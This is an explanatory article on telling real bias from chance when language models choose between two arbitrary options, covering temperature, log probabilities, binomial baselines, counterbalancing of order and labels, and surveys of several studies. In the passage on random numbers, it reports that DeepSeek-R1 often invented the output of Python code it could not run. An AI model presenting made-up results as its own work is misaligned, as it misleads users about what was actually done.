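# Telling real bias from random noise when a language model chooses between two arbitrary options

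## How a language model makes a forced choice

A forced-choice test asks a language model a question and accepts only one of two given answers. The options can be arbitrary, meaning that they do not differ in any way that matters for the question. For example, the prompt might be "Choose one of these names: Dovil, Tamek. Reply with the name only," where both names are invented. In each trial, a researcher sends the prompt in a new conversation and records the answer. After 100 trials, the tally might be 58 for Dovil and 42 for Tamek. Any departure from 50/50 is a skew, whatever its cause, and the cause is hard to find.

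Some researchers run such tests to learn what a model prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500. Each described a possible state of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked the model which state it would prefer and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, they recorded the probability that it would choose one state over the other.

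Some researchers use forced choices to audit models for bias. Companies train their models to hedge when a user asks for a value judgment, so open questions often get evasive replies. Jee and Shaw (2026) point out in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* that a two-way choice avoids this hedging. They asked eight models to pick the film they preferred from a pair, 20,000 times per model. When a film that critics admire but few people have seen was paired with a box-office hit without critical standing, each model picked the admired film between 66% and 88% of the time.

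Both studies used meaningful options and looked for a skew. An arbitrary pair can serve as a control for such tests. If a model picks Dovil from an arbitrary pair 58% of the time, then its picking one politician over another 58% of the time in the same format is weak evidence of a political lean.

Developers increasingly let models make small decisions inside software. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the October launch of a "Decisions API", which turns text and images into answers of a fixed type and takes up to 400 questions per request. A developer who uses a service like this to break ties between equally ranked suppliers would want to know whether it always breaks them the same way.

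### From scores to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text: a word, part of a word, or a single letter. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the answers differ from the most probable one. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and does the same for the next token.

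Suppose the prompt labels Dovil as A and Tamek as B and asks for the letter, and suppose no other token has a real chance. The sum then has only two terms, and the formula reduces to

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(z_A - z_B)/T)}$$

The two scores affect the probabilities only through the gap between them. If the gap is 0.2 in favour of A, then at temperature 1, exp(−0.2) is about 0.819, and the probability of A is 1/1.819, or about 55%. At temperature 0.5 the gap doubles to 0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.670, and the probability of A rises to about 60%. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which here is always A.

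| Score gap in favour of A | Share of A at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

The last column is easy to misread. At temperature zero, the model always picks the option with the higher score, so repeating the question shows nothing more than the first trial did about the size of the gap. A researcher who asks about Dovil and Tamek 100 times and gets Dovil every time may think this shows an overwhelming preference, but a gap of 0.02 would produce the same result as a gap of 2.

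A split is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. A 60/40 split at temperature 0.5 and a 55/45 split at temperature 1 can come from the same model with the same bias. For a model that answers immediately, the gap between the two options' scores is $T \cdot \ln(p/(1-p))$, where $T$ is the temperature and $p$ is the share of answers that are A. Both splits give a gap of about 0.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the more general point that averaging over many answers reduces the noise without changing the expected result, whereas lowering the temperature changes the expected result too.

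It was reasonable for Jee and Shaw to use temperature zero throughout, because they learned from thousands of different film pairs and did not need repeated answers to any one pair. With a single pair of names, repeated answers are the only source of data.

Labeling the options A and B keeps the arithmetic simple because each letter is normally one token, while an invented name is usually several. A model might write "Dovil" as three tokens, for example. The choice then happens at the first token where the two names differ, and the rest of the name follows almost automatically. Labels avoid this but may introduce a label effect, a tendency to choose "A" whatever it stands for.

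### Why temperature zero can still give mixed answers

A language model sometimes gives different answers to identical prompts at temperature zero, although in theory the answers should be the same. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on their order. For example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

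Running a model involves a huge number of such additions. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the scores move slightly from one call to the next, which looks random to the user. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gave exactly the same result every time.

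A tiny change in the scores can flip the answer only if the two scores were nearly equal. Jee and Shaw's data fit this. They gave each model the same film pairs ten times at temperature zero and measured how often an answer matched the majority answer for its pair. The average was between 0.959 and 1.000 depending on the model, and three of the eight models never changed their answer to any pair in 400 calls. The flips were concentrated in comparisons between films of similar estimated strength.

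The gap between two arbitrary options is usually very small, so flips are likely. Suppose Dovil wins 70 of 100 trials at temperature zero. That 70% reflects how often server load happened to push the gap to one side of zero, rather than the kind of probability the formula gives. It could be different at another time of day.

Fixing the seed, the starting number for the random draw, does not solve this. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and includes the warning "Determinism is not guaranteed". Wang calls a fixed seed and a low temperature brittle ways to reduce noise because they work only for the exact same model.

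### Reading the probabilities directly

Some interfaces report the probability the model computed for each token. With these, there is no need to estimate it by counting answers. One OpenAI interface can return the log probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

Suppose the interface returns log probabilities of −0.65 for "A" and −0.85 for "B" at temperature 1. The probability of A is then exp(−0.65), or 52.2%, and the probability of B is exp(−0.85), or 42.7%. The remaining 5% belongs to other tokens, perhaps "Both" or "I". Among the two valid answers, A has 52.2/(52.2 + 42.7), or 55%. The difference between the two log probabilities, 0.2, is the score gap. "A" with and without a leading space can be separate tokens, so a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the variants that count as the same answer.

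One call produces a figure that would take thousands of trials to estimate as precisely by counting answers. This removes sampling noise, the variation between answers to an identical prompt that comes from the random draw of tokens, but only for that prompt. If the researcher swaps the names, changes the labels or rephrases the question, the scores will change, and the researcher can't tell from a reading of 55.0% by how much.

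Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between a model's answers to one fixed question, from data noise, the variation that comes from which questions the tester picked. Direct reading removes prediction noise but not data noise. The decimal place in a figure like 55.0% can therefore mislead, because the figure is precise only for one string of text, and most people who run the test want to know about the two names.

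### Models that reason before they answer

Everything so far assumes that the model's first token is its answer. Most leading models now write out a stretch of reasoning first, often hidden from the user, and answer afterwards. Each token of the reasoning is itself a random draw, so two trials with the same prompt can go different ways long before an answer appears. The probability of Dovil becomes an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write:

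$$P(\text{Dovil}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{Dovil} \mid r)$$

The two-option formula gives only the probability of the answer once the reasoning is written, and the reasoning may have largely settled the choice by then. Suppose 55% of the reasoning texts end in something like "I'll go with Dovil", and the model then answers Dovil with probability 0.99. The other 45% settle on Tamek, and Dovil then has a probability of 0.01. Overall, Dovil's probability is 0.55 × 0.99 + 0.45 × 0.01, or about 55%. But in a single trial, Dovil's probability at the final step will be either 99% or 1%, and both figures badly overstate the lean. For a reasoning model, the researcher has to run many trials and count the answers, or average the final-step probabilities over many separate reasoning texts.

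Counting is the only option left with the strongest commercial models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for custom temperatures or log probabilities, and the November entry for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, mentions no change. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires callers to remove both settings unless they turn reasoning off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow callers to turn reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't.

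Anthropic restricts sampling settings more tightly. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells callers to leave the temperature out, and reasoning on these models is always on. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, Anthropic's page about running code written for OpenAI's interface on Claude models, states that from Claude 4.7 onwards a temperature below 1 produces an error, the interface caps values above 1 at 1, and it ignores requests for log probabilities. In effect, the temperature is fixed at 1 for anyone outside the company.

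As a result, some recent study designs can no longer be repeated on newer models. Jee and Shaw's study included Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, and the same request to a current Claude model would fail. Researchers who need the scores themselves can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where they can see every score and set any temperature.

Some models decide for themselves how much to reason. Over 100 trials, such a model might reason at length in some and answer at once in others, so the tally would combine results from two procedures that may favor the options differently. Asking the model not to deliberate may not help. In Anthropic's testing, such instructions did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. The test record should therefore include the effort level, just as it includes the temperature for older models, and the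 number of trials in which the model reasoned, if the interface shows it.

### Answers that are neither option

Some trials will end without a usable choice. The model may refuse, name both options, say it has no preference, or invent a third name. It may also produce nothing. Reasoning tokens count towards the reply's length limit, and Anthropic warns that with a small limit the reply can end before any text appears. Someone who wants a one-letter answer can easily make the mistake of setting the limit too low.

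Companies now mark refusals explicitly, which makes them easier to count. OpenAI's interface returns them in a separate field, and Anthropic's gives "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a declined request can also fall back to another model if the caller has set this up. A question about Dovil and Tamek is unlikely to set off a safety filter, but an audit on a sensitive subject might, and a few of the counted answers could then come from a model other than the one being tested. The simplest precaution is to leave the fallback off and count the refusals.

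Invalid answers can determine even the direction of a skew. If 100 trials give 48 Dovil, 40 Tamek and 12 invalid answers, Dovil has 55% of the valid answers (48 of 88). Its share of all 100 would have been 60% if the 12 invalid trials had gone to Dovil, and 48% if they had gone to Tamek. A researcher who reports only "55% of valid answers" hides this possibility. It's better to set the rules for reading answers before the first trial, keep the raw text, and report the number of invalid answers for each version of the prompt. If refusals are more common when one particular name comes first, discarding them can create a skew where none existed. Asking again until a valid answer arrives has the same problem, because it discards the invalid answers without recording them.

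The alternative is to make invalid answers impossible. OpenAI's reference page describes a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's score before the draw. Adding 100 to both "A" and "B" excludes practically every other token and leaves the gap between the two scores unchanged. The caller can also impose an output format that allows only two values. Some older methods no longer work on every model. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply or forces it to call a particular tool.

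Forcing a choice can hide how often a model would have declined. If a model would have declined in 90% of trials and split the other 10% between the options 6 to 4, a forced format shows only a 60/40 split. That split is correct as a share of valid answers, but the model would rarely have chosen either option if it had been free to decline. A small batch of unforced trials will show whether this is happening.

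### Three readings of an uneven result

Back to the 58 trials for Dovil and 42 for Tamek, this time with no invalid answers. There are three ways to read them.

One explanation is sampling noise. A model with even odds on every trial will still produce a tally like this fairly often, as a fair coin does, and the binomial distribution gives the exact chance. If so, the 58 is due to chance, and a new batch of trials is as likely to lean towards Tamek as towards the other option.

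The skew may also come from the set-up. Dovil came first in the prompt every time, and the model may tend to choose whatever comes first (a position effect) or whatever is labelled "A". The wording of the question may also affect the answer. Such a skew is real in that it will recur in every new batch with the same prompt, and more trials will make it look more convincing, but it has nothing to do with the names. If position is the cause, the model will choose Tamek in most trials when Tamek comes first.

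The third reading is an option effect, a tendency to choose Dovil that remains after the researcher has balanced order and labels. The name may resemble common words in the training data, or its first token may be a more likely way to begin a reply. Because such causes could produce an option effect, it counts as a systematic preference only if it also persists across wordings and settings and predicts further choices.

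These three explanations require different remedies. More trials reduce sampling noise but don't remove effects of the set-up. Temperature zero and direct reading remove the random draw but don't rule out the other two explanations, so 100 identical answers can come from a position effect as easily as from the names. A tally of 58 can reflect all three at once, and the effects can also cancel out. If the model favours both the first position and Tamek, and Tamek is always second, the result may be 50/50 despite two real effects.

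## The split to expect if there is no bias

A model that picks Dovil and Tamek with equal probability on every trial will split 100 trials exactly evenly only 8% of the time. To judge whether a tally of 58 to 42 shows bias, a researcher needs to know how far from 50 the count tends to fall by chance alone.

The null hypothesis, the assumption under test, is that each trial gives Dovil with probability ½ and that no trial affects another. The number of Dovil answers in $n$ trials, $K$, then follows the binomial distribution:

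$$P(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The first factor counts the sequences of $n$ answers that contain Dovil exactly $k$ times. The second is the probability of any one sequence.

To find the spread, score each trial 1 for Dovil and 0 for Tamek. The average score is ½, and both scores lie ½ away from it, so the variance of one trial (the average squared distance from the mean) is ¼. The variances of independent trials add up. $K$ therefore has a mean of $n/2$, a variance of $n/4$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. Dividing by $n$ gives the standard deviation of Dovil's share:

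$$SD = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For 100 trials, the standard deviation of each option's share is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

| Trials | Standard deviation of the share | Counts that hold about 95% of results | The same range as shares | Chance of an exactly even tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
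| 20 | 11.2 points | 6 to 14 | 30% to 70% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40 to 60 | 40% to 60% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 469 to 531 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 4,902 to 5,098 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 0.8% |

A tally of 58 is within the range for 100 trials. A fair chooser produces a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in about 13% of batches. Over 1,000 trials, the same 58% would be a count of 580, which is five standard deviations above 500. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million batches.

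### How the order of the options changes the spread

The formula assumes even odds on every trial. A model with a position effect breaks this assumption even if the names don't affect its choices.

Take a model that picks the first option 80% of the time, and give it 50 trials with Dovil first and 50 with Tamek first. On average it will pick Dovil 40 times in the first batch and 10 times in the second, so the expected total is still 50. The variance of each batch is 50 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8. Together they have a variance of 16, which makes the standard deviation 4 points instead of 5. More generally, if $q$ is the probability of picking the first option, the standard deviation of an option's share in a balanced test is

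$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

This is largest when $q$ is ½ and falls to zero when $q$ is 1. A model that always picks the first option will choose Dovil 50 times out of 50 when it is listed first and 0 times out of 50 when it is listed second. Its total is exactly 50/50 every time the researcher repeats the test, although anyone who knows the order can predict every answer.

Real models can choose almost entirely by position and still produce an even split overall. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Letters such as J and F stood for the two choices. In one version, the prizes gave the matching player no reason to favour either letter, and Foster balanced the letters and their order across 12 prompts. When Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 reasoned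 before answering, it picked the first choice listed in all 1,440 replies. The other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. Pooled across the prompts, each choice's share was about half entirely because of the balancing.

The standard deviation returns to the usual 5 points if the researcher draws the order at random on each trial instead of fixing 50 trials each way. For the model with the 80% position effect, the chance of choosing Dovil on any one trial is then ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = ½. The position effect now adds noise to the tally. The model's own choices contribute 16 of the total variance of 25, and the random order contributes the other 9. If the model always picks the first option, all 25 comes from the order, and a tally of 58 for Dovil would mean only that Dovil came first 58 times.

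How surprising a tally is therefore depends on how the researcher handled the order. With the 80% position effect and balanced order, a result at least as uneven as 58 to 42 occurs in about 6% of batches, compared with 13% under the plain binomial. A researcher who applies the plain binomial range to a balanced test is therefore more likely to miss a real option effect.

### Even totals that hide a bias

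Pooling answers from several models or prompts can also cancel out opposite biases. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to choose between two words with equal probability, and showed each pair in both orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon". Combining the two models' answers would give a much more even split than either model produced.

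This may have happened in a larger study. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, asked 42 models to choose a word from each of 30 ordinary pairs. In the results Crow Tech published, the most evenly split pair was triangle and oval, at exactly 50/50 over 808 answers. Each model may have been close to indifferent, but the same total could arise if some models favoured "triangle" and others "oval", or if many picked whichever word came first, since the study used both orders equally.

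The exactness of the tie doesn't help to decide between these. A fair coin would tie over 808 tosses only 2.8% of the time, but this was the most even of 30 pairs. Alonso's released data file has separate results for each model, so it is the right place to look for cancellation. But each model gave at most 20 answers on this pair, and a fair chooser can easily land anywhere between 30% and 70% over 20 trials, so only strong leans would stand out.

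### What happens when a model has to flip a coin

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss and answer "Heads" or "Tails". They repeated the request 50 times in each of four languages, at temperature 1 and with reasoning turned off. The table gives the share of answers that went to the more frequent side.

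| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

If you toss a fair coin 50 times, the share of heads will be between 36% and 64% about 97% of the time. Of the 28 combinations of model and language, 21 fall outside that range, compared with about one expected from fair coins.

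The language can change which option a model favors and how strongly. Kimi K2.5 answered "Heads" 36% of the time in English and 66% in French, or 51% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly answered "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish but "Heads" in French. An English-only test is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will answer in another language, and pooled results from several languages can look fair even when the model is biased in each one.

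Models show a similar pattern when asked for random numbers. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests for a random number to six models in seven languages, and the favoured numbers varied with both the model and the language. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, shows its reasoning, which in more than 60% of cases included a proposal to use a random-number function in Python. The model could not run code, but it often invented a result.

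### Target probabilities other than one half

Uneven targets show more of what goes wrong. Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each target. When the target for "1" was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in 2% of calls. As the target for an answer passed 50%, all eight models went from almost never giving it to almost always giving it. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting allowed, made almost no difference.

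In effect, the models treated the more probable answer as the correct one. At exactly 50%, neither answer is more probable, so a small lean towards a word or a position can decide the outcome. The word pairs fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" when the target for "sun" was 50%, but picked "moon" every time when that target was 49%. An arbitrary pair such as Dovil and Tamek resembles the 50% case because nothing in the question favours either answer. That may be why slight causes can produce such lopsided tallies.

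Newer models behave much the same way. Foster gave six models nine target probabilities between 1% and 99%, again with balanced letters and order, and let them reason first. The three commercial models each made 120 decisions per target. At the eight uneven targets, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more probable letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less probable letter in 6 of 960 decisions, but would have chosen it about 166 times if it had matched the targets exactly.

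At the 50% target, the prompt asked for a named letter with probability ½ and "the other letter" with probability ½. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the named letter 63% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 84%, both outside the 41% to 59% range that chance usually produces over 120 trials. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 51%, but its choices depended on position. It chose the named letter 35% of the time when that letter came first and 67% when it came second.

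Offering more than two options does not remove the bias. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability so that an attacker could not predict the choice. They made 1,024 separate calls. A fair chooser would give each server about 25% of the inspections, but the least-inspected server got 3.4% from one model and 0.1% from each of the other two.

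### Tallies that are too even

Letting a model see its earlier answers brings the overall share closer to the target but makes the answers dependent on each other. In another part of Foster's experiment, each model made ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous choices. At the 50% target, five of the six models moved to between 49% and 55%. They did this by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, while a fair coin switches half the time.

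All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses about a quarter of the time, so random choices would have split evenly in about 12 of the 48 sequences. Yang and Zhang saw a similar lack of variation when they asked for ten answers in one reply. Each trial therefore needs a fresh conversation, because a tally of 500 to 500 from one long conversation may only show that the model balanced its later answers against its earlier ones.

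### Where the failure comes from

Models know about probability but can still fail to sample correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models could accurately describe a distribution of survey answers in one reply, but kept giving the same answer when asked to draw from it. In every model family the researchers could compare, models trained to follow instructions did worse than the base models they were built from.

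Gu and colleagues found the same contrast when they read the probabilities directly. Asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning disabled, Qwen3-8B put 66% of its probability on one digit, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Neither changing the temperature nor turning reasoning on or off corrected the sampling.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that training 12 models on prompts with known target distributions made them substantially better at sampling, including from types of distribution not used in the training. How evenly a model chooses therefore depends partly on its training and could change from one release to the next.

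### How far outside randomness helps

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) introduces verbalized rejection sampling, which describes the method in words for a language model. An ordinary program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The model receives the proposal and the target probability, then accepts or rejects the proposal. If the model rejects it, the program makes a new one.

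Suppose the target is 30% ones. The model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability 3/7. Out of 100 proposals, it would then accept about 50 zeros and 21 ones, and 21 out of 71 is about 30%. The model still has to make a random decision about the ones, which models do badly, but its mistakes affect only half of the proposals.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on four models with 101 targets from 0% to 100%, collecting 100 answers for each. Llama 3.1 70B's share of ones missed the target by about 20 points on average when it answered directly, and by about 6 with rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points with only 100 answers per target, so the method removed most but not all of the error. The other three models improved too.

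Part of the gain came from the new prompt. Llama's average error was still only about 12 points when the researchers removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1. Rewording the direct request to give both probabilities, instead of only the probability of a 1, also reduced an error of 25 points to 12. But the best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

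With a target of exactly 50%, the method becomes trivial. The model should accept every proposal, so the outside coin determines the choice and the model only reports it. It is simpler to give the model a random-number tool, as Foster did. Across the nine targets, the average error of the three commercial models fell from 15–19 percentage points to 2–3, which is about the error that chance would produce over 120 decisions per target even if a model followed the targets exactly.

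A developer who needs fair tie-breaks should give the model a random-number generator or leave the model out of the decision. A researcher measuring the model's own bias can't use the generator, because the tally would then reflect the generator's behavior instead of the model's. The researcher still needs 50/50 as a baseline to calculate how uneven a tally chance alone can produce. But 50/50 is a poor prediction of what the model will do. Most of the models in these experiments didn't split evenly even when the prompt asked them to, so a tally outside the binomial range is unsurprising in itself.

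## Separating order and labels from the options

If Dovil is listed first and labelled "A" in every trial, a skew towards it could come from its name, position or label, and running more trials of the same prompt can't separate the three.

People show position effects too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so nothing about them could explain why shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Unlike the stockings, two names always differ in some way, so a researcher has to swap their order to separate the effect of position from a preference for one of the names.

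### Four versions of one question

Counterbalancing means showing each option equally often in each position and under each label. With two names and two labels, this takes four versions of the prompt, each used for a quarter of the trials. The effects can then be separated with a simple model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{Dovil})}{P(\text{Tamek})} = o \pm p \pm l$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing Dovil, which is zero when the two names are equally likely. The terms on the right are the option effect $o$, the position effect $p$ and the label effect $l$. The position effect is added when Dovil comes first and subtracted when it comes second. The label effect is added when Dovil is "A" and subtracted when it is "B". The equation uses log-odds because adding effects directly to shares can give impossible results. For example, a position effect of 30 points would raise a share of 80% to 110%.

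Here is an example with an option effect of 0.2, a position effect of 0.8 and a label effect of 0.3.

| The prompt lists | Sum of effects | Log-odds of Dovil | Share for Dovil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Dovil, B: Tamek | 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| B: Dovil, A: Tamek | 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.3 | 0.7 | 67% |
| B: Tamek, A: Dovil | 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 | −0.3 | 43% |
| A: Tamek, B: Dovil | 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 | −0.9 | 29% |

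A researcher who sees only the shares can convert them to log-odds and recover the three effects. The option effect is the average of the four log-odds, 0.2. The position effect is half the difference between the average when Dovil is first (1.0) and the average when it is second (−0.6), which is 0.8. The label effect is half the difference between the average when Dovil is "A" (0.5) and the average when it is "B" (−0.1), which is 0.3.

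Estimating three effects takes only three measurements, so the researcher can use the fourth to check the model of those effects. The two prompts that list A before B should give the same average as the two that list B before A, and here both averages are 0.2. If the averages differ, the lean towards Dovil depends on the layout, perhaps because a list that starts with B looks odd. Labels without a familiar order, such as the J and F in Foster's experiments, are less likely to cause this.

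Leaving out some of the versions can be misleading. If Dovil is always labeled "A" and only the order changes, a model that always answers "A" will choose Dovil every time, which looks like a perfect preference for the name.

Many studies make a different compromise and always give the label "A" to whatever comes first. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that judge which of two answers is better. It proves that testing both orders separates the judge's preference from its position bias, whereas testing one order gives only their sum. But its prompts always label the first answer "Assistant A", so its estimate of position bias includes any label effect.

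Swapping the names reverses both nuisance effects at once, which is good enough for a researcher who only wants the option effect. The four-version design is for finding out whether labels or order are responsible, which varies by task. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports separate tests of labels and order on models that had already been trained to resist the two changing together. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges, the models' choices were 79.0% consistent when only the labels changed and 45.5% consistent when only the order changed. On another set, PreferenceBench, changing the labels reduced consistency slightly more than changing the order, to 62.8% compared with 66.9%.

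Arbitrary options are probably close to the worst case for position effects. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models questions with two possible answers. Position bias was nearly absent when a supporting text made one answer clearly right. It grew steeply as the researchers removed the text and then replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. A choice between Dovil and Tamek resembles the condition with two irrelevant answers.

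### Order and word effects in 42 models

Alonso ran a large test of this kind on 42 models, using ordinary words. According to Crow Tech, the prompt was "Choose one:" followed by two words and an instruction to reply with one of them. There were no labels, so only order needed balancing. Each model answered ten times per pair in each order at temperature 0.7. Alonso then repeated the test with a sentence of context before the prompt. The two runs gave 48,316 usable answers out of 50,400 planned, about half of them without context.

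The decomposition uses the half without context. In a pair such as sweet/bitter, "sweet" is the left word and "bitter" is the right word. In the original order, which showed the left word first, models chose the first word shown 75.8% of the time. In the swapped order, which showed the right word first, they chose the first word shown 59.3% of the time.

| Order | Share for the first word shown | Share for the left word |
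|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Swapped | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Average | about 67.5% | about 58.2% |

Each word came first equally often, so the average first-position share of 67.5% reflects position, and the average left-word share of 58.2% reflects the words. The log-odds of choosing the left word were 1.14 in the original order and −0.38 in the swapped order. That gives a position effect of 0.76 and an option effect of 0.38, so position mattered about twice as much in the pooled data.

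The 58.2% is an average over 30 pairs, in which preferences for left words and right words partly cancel, so it doesn't measure the typical strength of a word preference. Individual pairs were far more lopsided. Over both orders, "sweet" got 90.6% of the answers against "bitter", and "quiet", a right word, got 87.1% against "loud".

Some of the 58.2% may come from familiar word order rather than a preference for particular words. Several of the pairs are usually said in their original order, such as "up or down". If models lean more heavily towards the first word when the order is familiar, the calculation counts the extra lean as an option effect. Testing both orders can't distinguish this from a preference for "up". Invented names avoid the problem because neither order is familiar.

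Word frequency explains little of the model's preference. The model chose the more common word more often in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and the difference in frequency accounted for about 5% of the variation between pairs. It chose "mellow" over "sharp" in 70% of its answers, although "sharp" is more than ten times as common in English.

The study's headline figure is that models chose the first word 60.4% of the time, but this includes answers to prompts with context, which could outweigh all other influences. The share of answers choosing "bitter" rose from 10.1% to 99.8% when the prompt began with a sentence about coffee served without milk.

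Crow Tech's results varied a great deal between models. The table gives each model's first-position share over all its answers and a word-preference score from the answers without context. A score of 0 means every pair split evenly, and 0.8 corresponds to an average split of 90 to 10.

| Model | Chose the first word shown | Word-preference score |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 82.4% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8% | 0.15 |
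| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 47.8% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.8% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency, choosing the second word 65.2% of the time. Position hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash Preview's choices, but the model had very strong word preferences, so a test of position alone would have found it almost neutral.

A fair coin would score about 0.18 on average, because 20 tosses rarely split exactly evenly. LFM2-24B-A2B scored only 0.06 because position determined most of its answers, and choosing by position splits the total more evenly than chance would when each option comes first equally often. Its low score therefore suggests a strong position effect, not random choice.

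The study has other weaknesses, most of which Alonso points out. The same open-weight model's first-position share could vary by up to about 8 points depending on which company served it. Two models caused nearly all the failed answers. Ten answers per model, pair and order are very few. Crow Tech puts the 95% margin at about 15 points either way, but that is the margin for 40 answers, and for ten it is about 31. The pooled results are solid, but a claim about one model and one pair would need a new test. Alonso also stresses that the study measures behaviour and doesn't show that a model likes anything.

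### Robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference

When a model picks whatever comes first, it may have no preference between the options, or it may have one that the position effect hides. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) distinguishes these cases by asking the same question in both orders at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1.

- A preference is **robust** if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and still picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
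- It is **fragile** if position decides the answer at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is **indifferent** if position decides at temperature 0 and the options split evenly at temperature 1.

In their example, option *a* is worth 5 to the model, option *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks *a* when *a* is first (5.2 to 5.1) and *b* when *b* is first (5.3 to 5), so it looks indifferent.

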